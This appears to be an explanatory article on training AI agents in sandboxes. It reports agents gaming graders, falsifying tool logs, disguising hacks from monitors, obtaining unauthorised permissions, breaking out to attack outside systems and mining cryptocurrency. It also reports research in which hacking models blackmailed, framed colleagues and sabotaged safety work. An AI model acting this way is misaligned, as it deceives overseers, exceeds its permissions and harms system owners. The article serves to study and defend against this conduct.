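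In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social network and make its "updated" time show a particular value. The interface had no setting for the time, so the agent explored its environment, obtained permissions it was not supposed to have and changed the time directly. This kind of behaviour also earned reward. The post matched the instructions exactly, so a grader that checked only the post would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI concedes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts is hard to draw in training, because a good agent should often look for shortcuts.

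OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating increased over the training runs that preceded the break-in. The models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Probing of systems outside the task also increased during one of these runs, particularly when the expected tools were missing or broken. OpenAI's chart covers only part of that run, so it doesn't show whether the increase followed a curve like the one in the table. The calculation does predict a steady increase in behaviour that is rewarded.

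In hacking tasks, agents also tried to hide how they had obtained their answers by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. Their reasoning was explicit about the deception, which was aimed at automated graders. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. It also reported that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use changed the final logs that its graders and monitors saw.

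Independent investigators reached a less reassuring conclusion about the July evaluation runs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool use in at least 96 of them (roughly 7%). All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they could not rule out subtler ones, which would be harder to spot. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different copy of the record than the investigators did, but neither account includes that detail.

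### Tasks that nobody can solve

Honest work on an impossible task earns 0, so by the calculation above, an audit would have to catch every hack to keep hacking from scoring higher than honest work. Xiaomi's trainers discard any group of attempts in which all succeed or all fail, so an impossible task has no effect on training until an attempt cheats successfully, and the model can learn only the hack from it. If one of 16 attempts cheats successfully, the group's average reward is 0.0625, and the update weights the cheating attempt by +0.94 and each honest failure by −0.06.

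Trainers create such tasks without meaning to. On May 8, 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to break into one of the few services it could reach.

Unsolved tasks strongly attract cheating. In the evaluation behind the July break-in, each of the 198 tasks that no model had solved was, on average, about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as a solved task. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work.

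It is hard to tell whether a task that no model has solved is impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended weakness. Yet models have produced accepted answers to 78% of the tasks. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the accepted answers used a route the designers did not intend.

Removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest solvable ones, which are valuable in training, so a builder can instead test whether each task has a solution. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, requires each coding task to come with a reference solution that passes the grader, and requires the grader to reject an attempt that does nothing. A task that depends on an unreachable file would fail this check if the reference solution runs under the same restrictions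 as the agent.

Some broken tasks will still get through, so an agent needs a way to report them. If a grader gives a reward of 0.2 for correctly reporting that a task is broken, the audit has to catch 80% of hacks on that task instead of all of them. This reward must be smaller than the reward for solving a task, and the grader must check that the task is broken. Otherwise the agent may learn to give up on hard tasks, much as Cursor's agent learned to ask questions instead of risking an edit.

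### What false records do later

A false reward distorts one update, but a corrupted record of the run can cause trouble for much longer, starting when people use it to find out what went wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuilt old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had initially blamed the model. They found it useful to check the grader first when several independently written programs agreed with one another but not with the grader.

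*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found a similar mistake on a public leaderboard for customer-service tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way. A general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader had scored only 51% of them and the software had stored the rest as failures. This put the agent 13 points below a specialised one, which suggested that general agents are less accurate. The gap closed once Liu graded every conversation. A developer who trusted the leaderboard would have tried to fix an agent that was performing about as well as the specialised one.

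Developers often train later models to imitate records of successful runs, so a hack that passed as a success becomes an example to copy. *IQuest-Q1* gives this contamination as a reason to audit transcripts before training on them. The grader can also contaminate records. In the benchmark that Chen and Liu both examined, the grader carries out the reference solution through the same software that logs the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions listed as the agent's own in 68% of 2,334 published records. In 58 of them, the agent had taken no action, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. A model trained on these records would be learning from the benchmark's answers, so its later score on that benchmark would be a poor measure of its ability.

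The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the errors and posted warnings within about five weeks. The archived records have not changed, so anyone who trains on them has to read the notice and remove the extra actions. Trimming the end of each record is not enough, because some of these actions are in the middle.

False records also distort safety measurements, in either direction. Liu describes four result files whose scores fell by 59 to 82 points when a newer version of the grader rescored them. The grader had rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools but still printed a score. If a test of dangerous abilities failed this way, the model would look harmless. If agents hacked the test, the model would look more capable than it is. Altered logs can also hide misconduct. Suppose agents break a rule in 50 of 1,000 rollouts and falsify the log in 30 of those. A monitor that reads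 the log would report a rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%.

### Keeping the grader and the log out of reach

The most direct defence is to stop the agent from changing the tests and software used to grade it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately gave a model write access to its own grading software, and notes that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than changing the model. When a rollout ends, the trainer can stop the agent's programs, copy its work to a second sandbox and run a clean copy of the tests there, so an agent that deleted the test file during its run has deleted only its own copy.

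The log should also be kept outside the sandbox. At DeepSeek, the trusted servers that run the model can record each command as it leaves and each reply as it arrives. This record accurately shows what came back from the sandbox, but a program inside the sandbox can send a false reply. Liu recommends labelling every recorded action with the program that performed it, which would have prevented the mix-up between agent and grader.

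A separate grader still has to receive the agent's work, and that connection needs protecting. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tasks about repairing failed computer systems, reports that a flaw in an earlier version of the environment let an agent run its own code on the separate grader.

Builders can catch many accidents by giving the grader answers whose quality they already know. *POSEIDON* (2026), which builds training tasks from scientific software, requires the reference answer to come out the same in two separate runs. The grader must also accept that answer and reject at least two wrong ones. In an audit of 600 of its tasks, 573 met every criterion, and the other 27 (4.5%) failed at least one or could not be verified. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 tasks would contain about 450 doubtful ones, and training would use them repeatedly.

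Training software needs to record a crash as a separate outcome, neither a pass nor a failure. Recording it as a pass rewards whatever the agent did, including causing the crash, while recording it as a failure punishes the agent even if its work was good. *POSEIDON* marks such cases as unverified. *IQuest-Q1* goes further and handles failures according to their cause. The model learns from its own mistakes, the trainer masks faults in the environment, and a fault in the grader keeps the rollout out of training.

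### Auditing high scores

Protecting the grader does not prevent an agent from looking up an answer, so someone also has to check how agents earned their rewards. Before training, Xiaomi removes leftover files that could reveal a solution, cuts the sandbox's network access, and has another agent search for remaining hacks. That agent found many that the builders had missed. They fixed these and repeated the search until it found no more.

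During training, Xiaomi audits transcripts and uses a model-based grader that can set the reward of a confirmed hack to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final runs, but this figure includes only the hacks that the grader detected. With 25,000 rollouts per update, 2% would be 500 hacks in each update.

Scoring a caught hack as zero works better than discarding the rollout. A discarded rollout counts neither for nor against the behaviour, while hacks that escape notice still earn more than average, so the agent learns to hack more often unless the audit catches every hack. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded rollouts with invalid commands and its agent learned to issue them. *IQuest-Q1* excludes confirmed hacks from its training data, which makes sense for examples that a model will imitate, and also describes plans to penalise hacking during reinforcement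 learning.

Auditors with limited time are more likely to find hacks if they read only the rollouts that passed. In the two-behaviour example, 1,000 rollouts contain on average about 200 honest passes and one hack. A random sample of 300 rollouts has a 26% chance of including a hack, compared with 78% for a random sample of 300 passes. Passes on tasks that agents almost always fail deserve the closest reading.

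The audit should also record failed attempts to cheat, because if the agent then solves the task honestly, the update reinforces the attempt along with the solution. *Incident-Arena* distinguishes suspicious behaviour, deliberate exploits, and exploits that earned reward.

### When the grader has to read the agent's work

Some graders can ignore almost everything the agent writes. The one in *Anchor* (2026), a set of business-software tasks, checks only the final state of the system. An agent cannot raise its score there by writing something persuasive, but the grader also cannot detect that the agent reached the right state by forbidden means. To judge conduct, an essay or a research plan, a grader has to read text that the agent produced, so the builder cannot put all of the grader's input out of the agent's reach.

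OpenAI lists persuading model-based graders among the known forms of reward hacking, and its agents have printed text intended to mislead a grader. Lampson's masking does not help here, for the same reason that a trainer cannot mask the rollout.

When a task has a reliable test, the trainer can limit how much reward an agent gains by persuading the grader. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result, which is 0 or 1, by a score for the quality of the code and a score for how the agent worked. If the code fails the test, the reward is 0 however persuasive the agent is. If the code passes and deserves scores of 0.5 and 0.6, the reward is 0.3, and flattering the grader could raise it to at most 1. Tasks without a test lack this check on the grader's judgment.

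For its other coding tasks, Xiaomi has a grader compare all the attempts at a task, inspect the code and run its own tests. If the grader returns no usable result, the trainer falls back on the test result alone. This keeps training going, but an agent whose output confused the grader would escape its check for hacks.

Training against a grader that reads the agent's work can also teach agents to hide their hacks. Suppose an agent has two versions of a hack. It uses the open version in 1 rollout in 1,000, and the grader catches it 90% of the time. It uses the disguised version, which comes with a plausible account of honest work, in 1 rollout in 100,000, and the grader catches it 10% of the time. If honest work earns a reward of 0.2 and the update is the same as before, the open version earns 0.1 on average and fades, while the disguised version earns 0.9 and makes up most rollouts after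 33 updates. In the first ten updates, the audit seems to be working because the share of rollouts with a detected hack falls by about a third, but the share with an undetected hack more than triples.

A trainer can make it harder for an agent to disguise what it did by withholding the agent's explanations from the grader when it can judge the work without them. The trainer can also have people review a sample of high-scoring rollouts and keep their verdicts out of the reward, so that training does not push the agent to deceive those reviewers. A growing gap between their verdicts and the grader's is a reason to stop the run.

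## Whether habits learned in a sandbox stay in the model

A habit that did no harm in a disposable sandbox may stay in the model's updated weights. The isolation view depends on such habits fading or staying harmless, while the reward view predicts that they will reappear when people use the finished model.

A habit can carry over narrowly, when a model tries the same trick on a new task, or broadly, when it misbehaves in ways that training never rewarded. To cause harm after deployment, the habit must also survive any later training and appear under the instructions that real products give the model.

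### The same trick on new tasks

The evidence for narrow carry-over is fairly direct. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat on a toy task and then cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems. They cheated less often on the harder set, where cheating is more difficult.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error, did substantially more reward hacking than DeepSeek-V3. The rest of their training also differed, so trial and error may not fully explain the difference.

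The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests the same thing outside a designed experiment. OpenAI's agents earned reward during training for improvised collaboration, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it easier for them to come up with a secret message board during the July evaluation. The model behind most of the attack had trained while an earlier unintended board existed, and its agents then found a new way to build one. Without a copy of the model that never earned those rewards to compare it with, nobody can say how much the training contributed to the break-in.

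### From insecure code to bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a set of examples to imitate. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. What the model learned carried over broadly, which was a surprise. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

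According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. For example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour caused by training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Nature Asia reports that it also appeared in an open model from Alibaba, and that how it spreads between tasks remains unclear.

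*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two further comparison models that help narrow down the cause. One was trained on the same requests paired with secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second model had learned to write the same flawed code as the misaligned one, so the code alone cannot explain the misalignment.

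These experiments differ from agent training in two ways. The model imitated code it had not written, whereas an agent in a sandbox learns from its own attempts. Every example was also bad, while a real training run mixes hackable tasks with many sound ones.

### Reward hacking in realistic training

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study much closer to real training. They used coding environments from Anthropic's production training, with graders that a model could cheat. They told the model about some of the hacks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning until it hacked.

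The model then misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing a grader. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. Preventing the hacking also prevented this wider misbehaviour. Safety training with chat-style prompts eliminated the misaligned behaviour in chat tests, but Dubiński and colleagues report that up to 70% of the misaligned behaviour remained on some agentic tests, where the model acts as well as talks. The researchers made sure the model knew the hacks, so the study shows what can follow once a model hacks but provides little evidence of how often a model would start hacking unprompted.

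Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 coding problems and altered the tests so that a correct program would fail and the model had to hack to earn reward. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. Each run lasted only 24 updates. They ran each condition four or five times because runs with the same settings can turn out differently.

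The researchers tested the trained models for misalignment in three ways. An automated auditor held conversations to draw out bad behaviour, and a second model scored the transcripts on eight scales. In a simulated office, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. In a simulated trading firm, it could get the board to give it a larger role by inventing a compliance violation by a human colleague. Misalignment rose at about the point in training when hacking began, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack.

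In an AISI study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on hackable programming tasks. The models learned to hack fairly reliably, but their wider behaviour varied between models and between runs. When the instructions described the hacks, the most misaligned run averaged 6.4% across the tests and framed the colleague 27% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four, barely differed from a copy trained with the hacks disabled. Rewarding hacking can therefore lead to broad misalignment, but nobody can yet predict which training runs will produce it.

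### A general character or a rule tied to the setting

One explanation is that the model learns what kind of assistant it is. Its original training included text about honest and malicious characters, and bad examples make a malicious one a better fit. A small calculation shows why the insecure code had such different effects in the two groups. Suppose the odds that the assistant in the examples is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious assistant would slip in a flaw 90% of the time and a decent one 1% of the time. Each flawed reply then multiplies the odds by 90, so the probability of malice is about 8% after one reply and 89% after two.

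If the user asks for flawed code, a decent assistant would also write it 90% of the time. The odds stay at 1 to 999 because the reply fits both characters equally well. Training a neural network does not literally follow this rule, but the calculation matches the finding that the model was protected when the request permitted flawed code.

Jose and Stastny found further support for this explanation. They trained a model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After the model learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to a set of moral questions much more often than before. A model that learned to hack without being trained on the documents showed no such increase. When the first model learned to hack, it seems to have also acquired the traits it associated with hackers.

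Another explanation is that the model learns a rule tied to the training context. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour everywhere, or only where some feature of the examples is present. They report that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks, compared with 20% otherwise, even though the questions had nothing to do with code.

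Mixing harmless examples into the training data separates the two effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the usual questions. They repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, coding prompt |
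|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested the models only with ordinary prompts would conclude that they rarely misbehave. The harmless conversations discourage a general change in behaviour but do little to discourage one that appears only when the prompt looks like code. The misbehaviour is still broad, because even a question about making money can get a harmful answer if the prompt looks like code.

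The two explanations are compatible, and a model could learn a bad character that appears only in certain settings. That might be reassuring for a chatbot, but a coding agent works in settings much like its training sandbox, with the same commands, kinds of files and test programs. Such dependence on the setting may be why Anthropic's safety training, which used chat-style prompts, removed the misalignment from chat but left much of it in agentic work.

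### Whether later training removes the habit

Developers train a model in stages, so a later stage might undo what an earlier one taught. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers fell close to zero with ordinary prompts and to 0.41% with the coding prompt. Most of that 0.41% came from two of the eight questions.

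*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights as agents on 144 tasks, with another language model simulating the tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and wrote it into the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

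Plaut trained the models on pairs of recorded attempts, teaching them to prefer the one with the higher score. Some models trained on safety scores, some on helpfulness scores, and some on one and then the other. Other models, which had not supplied the training scores, then graded them on tasks held back from training. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived as

persistence = (S_both − S_help) ÷ (S_safe − S_help)

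Here S_both is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training, S_safe is the score after safety training alone, and S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone. For example, scores of 2.26, 2.5 and 1.0 on the scale of 0 to 3 would give a persistence of 1.26 ÷ 1.5, or 84%. Persistence averaged 84% in Plaut's experiments at both training strengths, with individual models between 64% and 105%. Plaut suspects that figures above 100%, which would mean that helpfulness training made a model safer, are noise.

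These agents kept most of their caution, which limits the claim that training for results makes an agent careless. But this does not show that good habits survive reward hacking, because Plaut used no reinforcement learning, rewarded no hacks, and tested small models. Plaut also could not rule out that the caution survived only because the helpfulness training was ineffective.

When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, because the later safety training overrode most of what the earlier stage had taught. But safer models were less helpful across all the runs, and training on both scores together did not avoid the trade-off. The test tasks also came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the experiment could not detect a bad habit that appears only in some other setting.

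OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment in which some early influences faded. It compared three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on as many about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

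The documents affected answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them, but the three versions did not differ significantly on agentic tests. Behaviour improved during reinforcement learning on all but one of the chat tests. Trial-and-error training therefore does not necessarily corrupt a model, and what a model reads beforehand can matter less than later training. The experiment does not show that habits fade when reinforcement learning itself has rewarded them.

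### Whether different instructions keep the habit from appearing

In OpenAI's tests on hacking challenges, attacks on outside systems fell a hundredfold when the company replaced the plain instructions it uses to evaluate research models with its product instructions and software. This suggests a habit that is strong in the laboratory can be rare in a product.

OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives the reduction but not the underlying rates. If the original rate were 50%, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.5%, or 5,000 attacks in a million such tasks. The instructions and the software both changed in the comparison, so it does not show which of them caused the reduction. It also covers only one kind of misconduct in one kind of task.

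Some users won't receive those instructions. Businesses that build on a model often write their own, and people who run a published model on their own machines can use any instructions or none. Dubiński and colleagues found that a seemingly trivial change of format brought misalignment back. Product instructions are a worthwhile safeguard, but developers who rely on them need to test the model under the instructions their customers write.

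### Permission to take the shortcut

If an innocent explanation keeps a bad example from changing the model's character, a trainer can supply one by telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, then leaving that statement out afterwards. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's study found that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun to use it in training Claude.

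Jose and Stastny got a similar result with a different model and different tasks. Their instruction included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to hack, but they scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, though their models showed so little misalignment to begin with that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

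An instruction that permits bad behavior during training can also trigger it later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that called for them. When the same instruction appeared in later tests, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. The trigger was harder to predict in a further experiment, where models learned to answer questions as Adolf Hitler would, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but they almost always did with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

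Dubiński and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's result may have been better because its model learned from its own attempts, as agents in a sandbox do, and wrote out its reasoning before acting. In one of their experiments, including written reasoning in the training examples lowered misalignment under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. They also think models associate cheating on a test less closely with evil than they do insecure code or Hitler, so a statement of permission has a weaker association to counteract. However, Anthropic's tests did not include the permission, so they would not have revealed whether it had become a trigger.

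Jose and Stastny tried to give permission in advance, so that it would protect a model even in training that its developer did not control. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model came to speak well of hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. When they then trained it on the hackable tasks, it became more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. The four runs with the documents had combined scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the probability that those four runs would all score highest is 1/126, or about 0.8%, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine.

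A developer therefore cannot check the remedy by asking the model what it thinks of hacking. The model also learned to hack sooner, probably because the documents described the hacks and made them seem acceptable. Instructions that permit hacking can speed it up in the same way, so they don't help a trainer whose main problem is that the agent isn't learning the task.

The same idea might apply to careless deletion. A trainer could truthfully tell the agent that its files are a disposable copy and that mistakes do no harm. By the reasoning above, an agent that deletes files under that instruction should learn less general carelessness. None of these experiments tested this, and the agent's caution would depend on its instructions being right. In several of the incidents of 2026, the instructions described a simulation, but the agent could reach the internet.

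### A test in live work

The most informative experiment would train two groups of copies of one model on the same tasks, but the graders for one group would contain loopholes that give a reward. Jose and Stastny came close to this, but they tested only one model, on artificial tasks and in invented scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour. A fuller version would also give both groups the developer's usual safety training and product instructions. The copies would then do ordinary work, and reviewers who did not know which group each copy came from would count destructive actions, false reports and attempts to get round a limit.

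Such a test would have to be large, because harmful acts in ordinary work are probably rare. Suppose that copies trained on sound tasks do something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, and copies trained on hackable ones do so twice in 10,000. The developer would need about 235,000 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the hackable tasks made harm ten times as common, about 11,000 would be enough. Each group would also need several separately trained copies, because a single unlucky training run could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the hackable tasks.

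To protect customers' files during the test, each agent could work on a private copy of a customer's project, and a person would have to approve its outgoing messages before they were sent. Any deletions would count in the results but leave the original project intact. A company with as many users as Cursor or OpenAI could collect enough tasks quickly if customers agreed to take part.

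## Harm that never leaves the sandbox

An agent can cause harm without anything leaving the sandbox, because people outside can have a stake in what is inside. They may own it, it may contain facts about their lives, or somebody may later use it against them. For example, deleting a project from a disposable copy leaves nobody worse off, but the same deletion is a harm if the sandbox held the only copy of somebody's work. A system inside the sandbox may also have a stake of its own, though this is much less certain.

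### Valuables and computing time

A reset restores the clean copy of the sandbox that its builders saved, so it cannot recover anything created since. Suppose a laboratory lets an agent run an experiment for three weeks, and on day 20 the agent deletes some results, mistaking them for temporary files. A reset would return the experiment to day 0 and erase the remaining results too. The staff would do better to freeze the sandbox and try to recover the deleted files.

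Regular copies limit this kind of loss. ROCK, the sandbox system that *Let It Flow* (2025) describes, can save a sandbox's current state as an image, a template from which new sandboxes start. With a copy every 24 hours, a failure at a random moment destroys 12 hours of work on average, and copying every hour reduces that to half an hour. If the agent corrupts the results and nobody notices for days, the newest copies will contain the corruption too, so the laboratory also needs older copies stored where the agent cannot write. A dataset is easier to protect, because the builders can give the agent read-only access and keep the original elsewhere.

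Computing time, once used, cannot be restored from a copy. *Let It Flow* is the developers' own account of ROME, an agent for coding and other multi-step computer work built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Early one morning during the training work, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of violations from the team's servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but their training records showed that the alerts coincided with rollouts in which the agent was running code. Among other things, the agent had used some of the team's GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training, to mine cryptocurrency, though no task had called for this.

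The developers write that the mining took computing power away from training, raised their costs and exposed them to legal and reputational risk. They don't give a figure for the loss. An agent that diverted 5% of 1,000 GPUs for two weeks would use 16,800 GPU-hours, or about $34,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company can absorb a loss of that size, and it falls on the party that chose to run the risk.

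ROME's sandbox did not fully contain it. The developers say the behaviour occurred "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox", and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that they tightened the restrictions afterwards. A sealed sandbox would have made the mining worthless, since a miner earns nothing unless its results reach an outside network. But the agent could still have wasted just as much hardware time on a calculation that nobody received.

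ROME's developers learned of the problem from the firewall, not from their training curves, as one would expect if the reward depended only on the task. Resetting a sandbox stops any mining in it but doesn't recover the computing time already used. Builders can limit this waste by capping each sandbox's computing time from outside, which works whatever the agent learns. ROME's developers also trained the model on practice tasks that contained hidden security traps and on example solutions that avoided them.

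### Real people's data as practice material

Agents learning office work need an office to practise in, and real offices are messier than invented ones in ways that help training. According to Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, builders of training sandboxes are buying the workplace messages and emails of start-ups that have closed. One intermediary, SimpleClosure, has processed nearly 100 deals for such companies in a year. Small (2026) reports in *Don’t Delete Your Old Slack* that about 200 businesses a day sign up with another intermediary, micro1, to explore selling their records.

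Employees may never learn that their messages were sold. In August 2026 Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data with a $10 million bid, according to Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training*, and the flight attendants' union objected. The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that more than 120 US lawmakers urged the two companies in October to protect former employees' privacy. Google said it was not seeking personal information and that an independent party would leave it out or de-identify it. The dispute is about AI training in general, but sandboxes use the same kind of material.

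European data-protection law applies to such material as soon as a developer stores it, even if no outsider sees it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storage, consultation, use, erasure and destruction. The University of Cambridge's glossary *GDPR* summarises this as doing anything with personal data. The main duties fall on whoever decides why and how the processing happens. When an agent in a sealed container opens a stranger's email to find a date, its developer has therefore processed personal data.

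Some events in a sealed sandbox could also count as personal data breaches. The GDPR's definition covers breaches of security that lead to accidental loss or destruction of personal data, as well as disclosure. An agent that wiped the only copy of a clinic's patient records might therefore cause a breach even if no data leaked.

Processing can be lawful, but the developer needs a legal basis, and many would claim a legitimate interest. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board that brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, explains the test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, meaning there is no less intrusive way to reach the same end. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest, and the authorities consider what those people could reasonably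 expect.

Using real company archives seems unnecessary if agents learn about as well from an invented company's records, which a developer could test by training agents on both. It also seems to go against employees' expectations, because few who complain about a manager in a private message expect the complaint to be used to train an AI agent.

Removing names first helps only partly. Lawyers writing for Mondaq point out that identifying details are much harder to remove from millions of messages than from a table with a column for names. Small reports that Ali Ansari, the head of micro1, concedes that the process is not foolproof. Under the European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”*, data that someone could still use to re-identify a person remains personal data.

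That rule may change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a proposal to amend the GDPR. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the proposal would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when disguised data falls under it. The same file could then be personal data for the company that sold it but not for a buyer with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb disagrees, arguing that the proposal narrows the definition and presumes that companies training AI have a legitimate interest. The proposal is not yet law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament must wait until its members agree on their own position.

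People can reasonably disagree about how much harm the data does if nobody ever reads it. An employee nobody identifies has lost little except control over their own words. But some people, such as the reviewers who read transcripts, can see the data even in a sealed sandbox. Meta suspended a project to record its employees' keystrokes for AI training after the data became visible to more people in the company than intended. According to IBTimes UK, the material reportedly included private conversations and performance records. The sandbox may also not stay sealed, as OpenAI found with the 53 user images.

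Resetting a sandbox does not remove the data, because the clean copy contains it. If 16 agents attempt the same task in each of 100 updates, the same emails pass through 1,600 sandboxes. The rollout records keep whatever the agents read, and the weights may keep some of it. The EDPB warns that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that someone may be able to extract it. To delete one person's messages, a developer would have to remove them from the task files, the saved sandboxes and the logs, and might still have to retrain the model.

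### Dangerous products in logs and checkpoints

An agent that practises hacking will sometimes write a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to do something the software's owner did not allow. An agent that practises chemistry or biology might produce a design for something toxic. Neither hurts anyone while it stays in the sandbox. But the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that attacks devised by agents can work on real systems.

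Resetting the sandbox deletes its copy of the exploit, but by then the trainer has normally recorded the rollout for the update, including any code the agent typed. The exploit is then outside the container, among the records of ordinary rollouts, though still in the developer's custody. Engineers like to collect such records in one place, and ROCK's developers list centralised logging among its features. Central storage makes faults easier to find, but it also makes the exploit easier to steal, so the developer has to guard the log as carefully as the sandbox.

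If training produces working exploits at a steady rate, the size of the store is proportional to how long the developer keeps its logs. At an invented rate of ten exploits a day, the store holds 3,650 at any time if the developer keeps its logs for a year, and 300 if it keeps them for 30 days.

However, deleting everything quickly would destroy evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied on stored transcripts to investigate the July break-in, and auditors often look for reward hacking weeks after the event. A developer can keep most of the evidence by replacing the exploit in the ordinary log with a short description and a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the file. If a suspicious file turns up later, investigators can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one in the log. For the few cases that need the full text, the developer can keep it in a small, separate store.

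Different products also stay dangerous for different lengths of time. An exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker releases a patch and users install it, so the developer should tell the maker promptly if the flaw is real and new. Many practice tasks use old flaws or ones that the builders planted. A hazardous design may stay dangerous for decades because nobody can patch human biology, and the developer has little reason to keep the design once the grader has scored it.

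Few staff need access to the separate store, and each visit should be recorded. Agents might read it too. A developer who lets agents search old logs, or trains a later model to imitate successful rollouts, passes the exploit to systems that had never found it themselves.

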